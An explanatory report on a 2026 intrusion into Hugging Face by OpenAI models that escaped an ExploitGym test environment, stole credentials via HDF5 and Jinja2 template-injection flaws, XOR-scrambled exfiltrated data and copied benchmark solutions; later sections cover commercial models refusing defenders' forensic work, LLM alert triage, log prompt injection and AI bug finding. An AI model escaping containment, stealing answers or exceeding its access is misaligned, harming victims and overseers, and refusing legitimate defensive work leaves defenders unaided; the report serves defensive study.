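Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test them on ExploitGym, which Willison (2026) describes as a benchmark of whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. The models got out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's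 solutions and set out to steal them.

### Why a dataset can be dangerous

Hugging Face's servers open the datasets people upload, for example to convert them and make them searchable, so an attacker with an account can choose what these servers read. A malicious dataset can therefore harm Hugging Face itself, unlike the malicious models described earlier, which harm the people who download them.

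A dataset can include a configuration that tells the loading program where to find the data. Hugging Face ran this program on workers, the parts of its live system that process uploads. The workers also held passwords and keys. The agents found two flaws in the loading program.

One involved HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to another file for some of its contents. Hugging Face kept a list of web addresses from which a dataset could load data. According to Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, this list stopped the agents' earlier attempts to make a worker fetch credentials from the cloud provider's internal service. But the list did not cover files on the worker's own disk. The agents uploaded a dataset that pointed to those files, and the site returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the agents the worker's passwords and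 tokens, and the source code of the program they were attacking.

The other flaw was a template injection. A template is a text with blanks for a program to fill in, and Jinja2, the template language involved, allows code in the blanks. Hugging Face's program ran code that the agents had put in a dataset's configuration, which gave them control of the worker. This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and engineers have known for years how to prevent it. The agents could exploit both flaws without fooling an AI model.

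The disclosure of 16 July had said that both flaws allowed attackers to run code, and that the first was in a feature for loading datasets with custom code. Hugging Face's detailed account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), described the first as the file-reading flaw instead. The correction matters to other companies that process uploads, because a company that relied on the first version might have switched off custom loading code and watched its workers for unexpected programs. Neither step would have stopped the agents from reading the passwords.

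### From one worker to several clusters

According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

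| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Reaching the internet and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The total includes preparations on other companies' systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. But on the Saturday the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds, so they could fail often and still make progress.

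Once inside, the agents moved mainly by using credentials they found along the way. Hugging Face runs its software on clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. Programs on a worker could get the credentials of the server they ran on from the cloud provider's internal service, and the agents used those credentials to request further access. They also found a signing key among one cluster's stored secrets. With it, they could issue their own identity tokens, which other systems accepted as genuine.

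The agents took their biggest step at 22:43 UTC on the Saturday, when they used a stolen credential for an account that several clusters shared. Someone had put this account in the administrators' group by mistake, so it gave the agents full control of those clusters. A VPN key left on a compromised machine also let them join the company's private network of 181 devices, and another credential let them write to its source code on GitHub.

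noze argues that these misplaced credentials did more damage than the unknown software flaws, and I find that hard to dispute on the facts it gives.

 

The shared account needed far less than administrator rights, and least privilege would have confined the agents to a much smaller part of the system. LiteLLM made a similar mistake when it gave its agents a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. Hugging Face has since blocked workers from the cloud provider's internal service.

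A human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but would probably have taken longer. According to the timeline, "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An account with excessive rights may do no harm for years if an intruder has to find it by hand, but agents that try thousands of paths over a weekend are much more likely to reach it. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* likewise concludes that AI changed the attack's speed and persistence more than its novelty.

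### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets of challenges and solutions. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read an internal database, including records tied to users' searches of datasets, but did not change it. According to noze, network records ruled out bulk copying.

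The company found no tampering with other public models or datasets, or with Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It also checked its software, because the agents had been able to write to the source code. A malicious change there could have spread to everyone who installed the company's libraries, as happened with LiteLLM. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the code, and the published packages matched their expected hashes.

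OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, which made some of the solutions public.

The agents' goals partly explain why the damage was small. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it set the command to be simulated rather than executed. A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or held it to ransom.

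### Noticing the intrusion

Hugging Face's security software collects records from across its systems, and a language model triages the resulting alerts, separating real signs of trouble from routine noise. According to the disclosure, the model-based system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals.

According to noze's summary, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nobody saw the whole picture during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late, but the disclosure does not give the time of the alert. The agents were still active on the Monday, about two days after they first got into a worker, and stopped only after the security team cut their network access.

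About two-thirds of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face says its improved alerting now pages a member of staff within minutes of a serious signal, "any day of the week". That suggests a serious weekend alert could previously have waited, though the company does not say how long this one did. Faster paging helps only if the software rates the warning as serious, so the company had to fix both the accuracy of its ratings and the speed at which staff see them.

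Even so, Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Rob T. Lee, formerly chief of research at the training organisation SANS, writes that the agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger an escalation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake password, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intruder, and defenders don't have to piece together weak signals. Agents that try every credential they find seem especially likely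 to use the fake ones, but the Hugging Face case did not test this.

### Rebuilding the attack from its logs

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. The log contained 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand, so the company gave it to analysis agents, which used a language model to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

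Much of the evidence was unreadable at first. The attacking agents had sent data out through ordinary public services, such as sites for sharing text, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. They had compressed the data, cut it into pieces and scrambled it with a key, using an operation called XOR. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same key twice restores the original message m:

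(m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m.

The investigators therefore needed the key k and the right order of the pieces. According to noze, decoding the traffic with the key revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. A company has to revoke every stolen credential, so if Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it might have left three-quarters of them working.

The logs also showed that the attacker was probably software. The signs Elastic lists include the agents repeating actions that had already succeeded, following skilled moves with malformed commands, and searching for terms from the benchmark. Elastic advises using such signs as context for other alerts, because none of them proves an attack.

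The agents had also scattered benchmark code across the servers, and according to SANS, the investigators could not distinguish it from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep inside a system. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Model-assisted analysis evidently helped establish what had happened, but the company did not rely on it to decide which machines were safe.

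A forensic model also reads text that an attacker wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. The disclosure mentions no attempt to exploit this. An attacker who expected a model to read the logs could plant instructions in them telling it to ignore certain actions, so investigators would be wise to check a sample of the model's findings against the original records.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

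Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies involved. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and on 20 July it published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running an open model for cyber defence. Prophet Security, itself a vendor, called the disclosure partly a product launch. OpenAI had a stake in how people judged its conduct.

Hugging Face is unlikely to have invented the account with mistaken administrator rights or the alerts that nobody escalated, because both details embarrass it. The companies also agree on the two flaws, but OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but noze noted in July that no outside forensic analysis of the intrusion had appeared.

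The claim about speed is the company's own estimate, and no team did the same work by hand for comparison. The disclosure that followed the fast reconstruction got part of the entry route wrong, and the corrected timeline took another 11 days. Nobody has said whether a model or a person made the mistake. The investigators were also unusually lucky to obtain the attackers' logs and the key to their messages, which a careful criminal would try not to leave behind.

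This one case shows that an open-weight model can do useful forensic work during a real intrusion. Hugging Face can report only the attacks it noticed, so the case can't establish how often model-based triage catches attacks. Controlled trials can measure that better because researchers know the right answer for every alert.

### Models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked work on malware and incident response. The timeline later identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (quoted by Forlini).

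An investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code and ask what they do, so defenders can send the same requests as attackers, as with vulnerability scans. The safeguards screened these requests without reliable information about who had sent them.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a quantised copy on its own servers. This also meant the team did not have to trust a commercial provider with the logs, which contained stolen credentials that still worked.

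The episode quickly became political. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that it made no sense to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. His argument is reasonable for forensic work, where the refusals delayed the defender without hindering the attacker. It is less persuasive for removing safeguards altogether, since they can still keep criminals from using the strongest models. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

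OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved defenders, and invited others to apply. Anthropic's verification programme has a similar purpose. Such schemes let a provider consider who is making a request as well as its content. The safeguards in July lacked information about who was making the requests.

They have drawbacks in an emergency. A company that applies only after a break-in may lose hours waiting for approval, and it still has to send its logs to the provider. Attackers would also gain from stealing an approved account. SANS argues that a company's fallback should be a model it has tested, not an exception process.

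Running a capable model privately takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it. Hugging Face had both, but a small firm may find trusted access the only realistic option. Whichever a company chooses, noze recommends that its incident plan name the model it will use if the usual one refuses, and that staff try that model before an incident.

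## Using language models to sort security alerts

A security operations centre usually receives far more alerts than its staff can examine. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person centre that protects NCSA, an American supercomputing institute. Between 2018 and 2022, its network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01 per cent of them were linked to a successful attack.

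Monitoring software records events such as logins and network connections, and raises an alert when an event matches a rule. Other software groups related alerts into incidents. A junior analyst then triages the alerts, closing each one or escalating it to a more experienced colleague. If the analyst mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody might look at it again.

About three-quarters of NCSA's alerts had a real cause. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks. Another 49 per cent were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched something suspicious but the organisation had a good reason for it, such as an old version of Java that it had decided to keep. To close these alerts safely, an analyst has to know the organisation as well as the attackers' methods. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts, so better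 sorting would not have caught them.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that at three in the morning someone fails to log in to an administrator's account at the wholesaler eleven times, succeeds from an unfamiliar address, and then connects to the customer database. A model-assisted system might handle the resulting alert in six steps:

1. It gathers records about the account, the address and the database server.
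2. It condenses them into a short summary.
3. It compares the events with MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which includes password guessing and moving from one machine to another.
4. It ranks the alert above most others, because the server holds customer data.
5. It recommends locking the account and disconnecting the server.
6. An analyst checks the evidence, perhaps phones the administrator, and decides.

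Microsoft Security Copilot, a separate product from the office assistant in the email leaks, does much of this. Freitas and Gharib (2026), who work at Microsoft, describe one of its newer agents in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*. The agent looks for malicious activity that an incident's original alerts missed. It chooses which logs to search, then searches once more using new names and addresses from the results. It stops after the second search because a single round often missed later activity, while further rounds brought in too much noise. It then considers several explanations, including innocent ones such as routine administration, and looks for evidence for and against each.

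An investigation by the agent typically takes 28 minutes and costs $2.04. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1 per cent of them correct. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the agent, and customers could not grade attacks it had missed.

### What a rare event does to a good detector

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. A detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

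10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real attacks

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms

It raises about 110 alarms, and only 9 per cent of them are real. In general, if p is the share of alerts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When the share of events that are attacks (p) is tiny, the false-alarm rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (d). Here, even a detector that caught every attack would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and added that staff who mostly see false alarms learn to ignore all alarms.

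Now suppose that a second check, as accurate as the first, examines only the 110 alarms.

| | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Second check is independent | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Second check repeats half of the false alarms | 9.8 | 50 | 16% |

Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to be wrong about an alert when the first is wrong. Two copies of a model that read the same summary are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misleads the first will often mislead the second. Phoning the administrator is a much more independent check. The second check cannot catch an attack that the first one dismissed.

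### The Security Copilot trials of 2023 and 2024

Microsoft itself ran the best-known trials of Security Copilot, using paid participants from outside the company. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) report them in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*. Half the participants, chosen at random, had Copilot. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other email fraud. They analysed the attackers' scripts, answered questions about the incident, chose a response and wrote a summary.

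| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 | 147 |
| Correct answers out of 15, without Copilot | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Correct answers out of 15, with Copilot | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary out of 15, without Copilot | 5.89 | 4.67 |
| Key facts in the summary out of 15, with Copilot | 10.61 | 6.95 |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 25.9% | 23.1% |

With Copilot, the novices answered the questions almost as well as the professionals. Edelman and colleagues caution that the tasks matched Copilot's abilities more closely than real work would. The professionals using Copilot were 26.3 per cent slower at choosing a response, probably because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

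The summary scores are weaker evidence. Even without Copilot, novices included more of the key facts than professionals, so the count is a doubtful measure of skill. A language model graded the summaries without instructions to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the seven true facts.

Novices also overestimated how much time Copilot saved them. They thought it had saved 38 minutes, but they finished only 5 minutes sooner than people without it. Some of the gap arose because many people without Copilot gave up early.

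A later Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared how long analysts took to resolve real incidents at 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot and 88 similar ones that had not. It covered about 95,000 incidents, leaving out any that took more than 12 hours. In the third month, adopters' resolution times had fallen by 30.13 per cent relative to the other group. The first two months showed no statistically significant change.

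The third month's result was barely significant (p = 0.0487), and the plausible saving ranges from almost nothing to about half. The organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot. As Bono and colleagues point out, one that had just received a bigger security budget might have bought Copilot and hired more analysts at the same time. The study measured speed, not whether analysts reached the right conclusion.

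Vendors often advertise larger savings. Elastic says its own security team cut triage from 30 minutes to under 3, a saving of more than 90 per cent. That could be true, but the before-and-after figure has no comparison group. A Microsoft brochure for Security Copilot includes projected benefits for a "fictional, composite organization". A saving of about a quarter on suitable tasks seems a safer assumption for a company deciding whether to buy such a tool.

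### Analysts who stop checking

Microsoft's 2025 trial produced a much larger gain and the clearest evidence that a model's verdict can make people less careful. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 outside analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some worked unaided, and others saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons.

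Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. About 83 per cent of this gain came from the order of the queue and from a rule that the agent closes emails it considers harmless, so that nobody spends time on them. The figure of 6.5 holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the collection. The gain would fall to 3.1 times if a fifth of all emails were malicious, the agent missed a fifth of those, and a fifth of the emails it labelled malicious were harmless.

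Bono falsified some of the agent's verdicts to see how analysts handled mistakes. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for unaided analysts. When it labelled a harmless email malicious, seeing the verdict made no significant difference. The analysts had been told that "harmless" verdicts were 95 per cent correct, so their trust was reasonable, but it made them a poor second check on the agent.

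Bono concludes that a company may as well let the agent close these emails by itself. This saves time, but analysts then have no chance to catch the malicious emails it misses. With the less accurate agent, the combined system caught 70 per cent of malicious emails, compared with 79 per cent for unaided analysts. The difference was not statistically significant, so Bono treats it as no loss of protection, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. A company could instead have analysts recheck a random sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

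People also get worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails become a smaller share of the total, according to an experiment cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Bono's analysts worked through a queue in which a fifth of the emails were malicious, so they may have been more alert than people doing the job every day.

### How well models investigate without help

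Some tests of models for this work are multiple-choice exams. As SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* points out, such exams do not test whether a model stops, escalates or looks elsewhere when it should.

*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, comes closer to real investigation. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company. A model receives an alert and a question, which it must answer by searching 57 tables of logs. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it includes the last step before the solution, 0.16 if it includes the step before that, and so on.

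GPT-4o scored 0.293 on average. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a score of 0.562 for GPT-5, and the version of the paper published in 2026 lists 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. The best models of late 2025 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o. The scores include partial credit, so 0.606 does not mean that Claude answered 60.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* by Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tests models without giving them anything specific to look for. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, a model gets a general briefing and between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records. It may run 50 searches and must then submit the exact times of the malicious events. In the paper, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8 per cent of the malicious events. In a comparison of 11 models, the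 same model averaged 46 per cent and none passed, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. The two figures use different measures, so the second does not mean that Claude found nearly half of the events.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI security software and so benefits if models look inadequate on their own. Simbian told SecurityBrief that it had reached 95 per cent accuracy in customers' networks by building its own software around the models. Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare, since a system that dismissed all 10,000 alerts in the earlier example would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

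A model's results can also vary greatly from one network to another. *HIDBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on recorded activity from several sets of computers. It reports precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. When attacks are very rare,

MCC ≈ √(precision × recall),

where recall is the share of malicious items found. On the dataset called TRACE, a precision of 1.000 and an MCC of 0.980 imply a recall of about 96 per cent. On THEIA, 0.857 and 0.283 imply only about 9 per cent. A company that had tried the model only on something like TRACE would have had no warning of this.

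Models do much better when someone has already found the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly across 135 alerts, though weaker models did worse. The models received the recorded network traffic for each alert, so they did not have to search a whole organisation's logs for it.

### Missed attacks and second opinions

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from two American universities and Google, examined what goes wrong when the model has to search. They replayed four days of a company's recorded activity and had GPT-4.1 judge 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. Each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, and the simplest and cheapest did best.

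The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. A search may return nothing simply because the model looked in the wrong place or at the wrong hour.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made it less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. The model made most of these changes without new evidence, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. This is some of the better evidence on unsupported findings in triage, since the model was reading attacks into records it had already judged harmless. Outright invention is harder to measure. Microsoft's newer detection agent uses software to check that the model's output is grounded in the evidence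 and to discard output that repeatedly fails, but Freitas and Gharib do not say how often the model invents things.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which makes the second opinion more independent. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict. Another, which receives the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A third decides between them or requests more evidence, and it requires stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. All the agents used the same model, so much of the improvement must have come from dividing the work among them.

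The results imply that AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. These rates, about 97 and 1 per cent, are close to the 99 and 1 per cent in the earlier example. In the benchmark, where 18 per cent of alerts were related to an attack, about 95 per cent of AIDA's escalations were correct. If only 10 in 10,000 alerts were related to an attack, about 8 per cent of escalations would be correct at the same error rates.

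AIDA might also do less well on other attacks. Its designers tested it on the same 1,247 alerts they had used to study the older methods' mistakes. All but five of the attack alerts came from attackers scanning websites for hidden pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites.

### Attackers who write for the model

Attackers can plant instructions in logs as well as in emails. For example, a web server's log records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and an attacker can put any text in either.

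*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text planted in artificial logs could make GPT-4o-mini classify attacks as harmless. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions never worked, but a forged note from a security administrator worked 68 per cent of the time. Labelling the log fields as untrusted data cut the forged note's success rate to 15 per cent.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict, 96 per cent of summaries were wrong. Making the model choose from fixed wording reduced this to 38 per cent. Without that restriction, nearly all the wrong summaries left out the attack or played it down, so software that looked only for a false "harmless" label would have missed them. This is worrying for triage because many analysts read the summary first and may never open the log.

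Newer models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but an attacker can easily try thousands of times. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific log fields behind any verdict that an alert is harmless, so that the analyst can check them.

Attackers may also put text in software packages to influence the AI models that review them, as Amazon expects. In *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, Wes (2026), a writer for the threat-intelligence newsletter AlphaHunt, separates what investigators have observed from what they expect. Microsoft has seen attempts to inject instructions into AI-run workflows in code repositories. Snyk reported a case in which text in a public issue, a post typically used to report bugs, reached an AI agent that could run commands. This opened a path to an unauthorised release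 of Cline, a coding assistant. Nobody has shown how often text inside a malicious package has caused an AI reviewer to approve it. Wes advises companies not to give the reviewing model access to passwords or to any tool that can change or publish software.

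## Using AI to find and repair software flaws

Besides helping with triage once an attack has begun, language models can find flaws in software so that developers can repair them before anyone exploits them. How well they do this is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source programs and counting how many the competing systems found.

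Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on programs written in C and Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

### How a competing system worked

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares all seven systems using their code and the organisers' records. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.

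All the systems used fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones crash it. A fuzzer changes its inputs more or less at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. This works badly when a program accepts only a strict format. For example, a random change to a compressed file usually makes the file unreadable, so the program rejects it before running the flawed code.

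A language model can read a program's code, work out its input format and write a short script that produces valid inputs for a fuzzer to vary. It can also pick out a suspicious piece of code and try to write an input that makes it crash. If the attempt fails, the fuzzer can use that input as a starting point.

An input that triggers a crash or similar failure is called a proof of vulnerability. It is much better evidence than a model's written opinion that the code looks unsafe, because anyone can run it and see the result. The system then tries to repair the flaw:

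1. The model reads the crash report and the surrounding code to find the cause.
2. It writes a patch.
3. Ordinary software rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

Two teams also fuzzed the patched program briefly, in case a slightly different input still crashed it.

Zhang, Park and colleagues ran fuzzing alone on the planted flaws to find out what the models added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs required more structured inputs. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

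### What the systems found, and what it cost

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some reports still contain lower percentages. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

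They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 such flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because they had longer to examine the results. The teams kept looking after the final, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easy to misread as the price of a repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so for each planted flaw that they repaired they spent

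$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300.

A company running one system would probably pay less than this, because the seven teams repeated much of each other's work.

Reliability mattered as much as clever methods. One challenge, based on the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why the systems in second and third place stopped scoring partway through. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

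### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw that caused it. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents inputs that triggered crashes from the planted flaws, then had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46 per cent) were wrong. The two highest-scoring teams in the contest did better, with about 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

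Some patches limited how many times an endless loop could repeat without fixing its cause. Another stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The patches passed the projects' tests because the tests did not cover these cases.

The agents in this comparison used models from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the automatic checks still miss whatever the tests don't cover. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites more recent work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own code, requires a person to approve each fix before the company deploys it, according to SecurityWeek.

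### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It limited access to a group of organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws first, an effort it called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

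Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg five million times without exposing the flaw, because a flaw often appears only with a particular input.

Anthropic says its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so the true number is probably higher, but outsiders cannot check the figure. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to Anthropic withholding details and denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans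 to report, so that people can later check whether it has altered the description.

The open-source results are better documented. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2 per cent) to be real.

That percentage may not hold for the other 31,590 findings, because Anthropic gave priority to reviewing those that seemed most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that "real" includes duplicates and bugs that the project's developers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Of 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical and that people had checked by May, only 62.4 per cent kept one of those ratings.

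Far fewer flaws have been through the whole process to a repair:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, projects patched about three flaws a day, while the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day. At that rate, the projects would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic does not learn of every patch.

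Some news reports give a much lower number of repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217, a figure from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reveals details in the ledger gradually, so the ledger may lag behind the company's total of 629. VulnCheck also compared the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone who could repair them. The repair rate for reported flaws, 12 per cent, is a fairer measure, but it is still poor.

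### The burden on maintainers

The maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers. For each bug report, they have to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write or review a patch, and release a new version. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports when Glasswing began. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

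Anthropic hired six outside firms to check findings before it sent them to maintainers. But the firms could not keep up, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports have gone out without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Anthropic also found in November that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings, so some maintainers may have had to read about the same problem more than once. In other cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic's report arrived.

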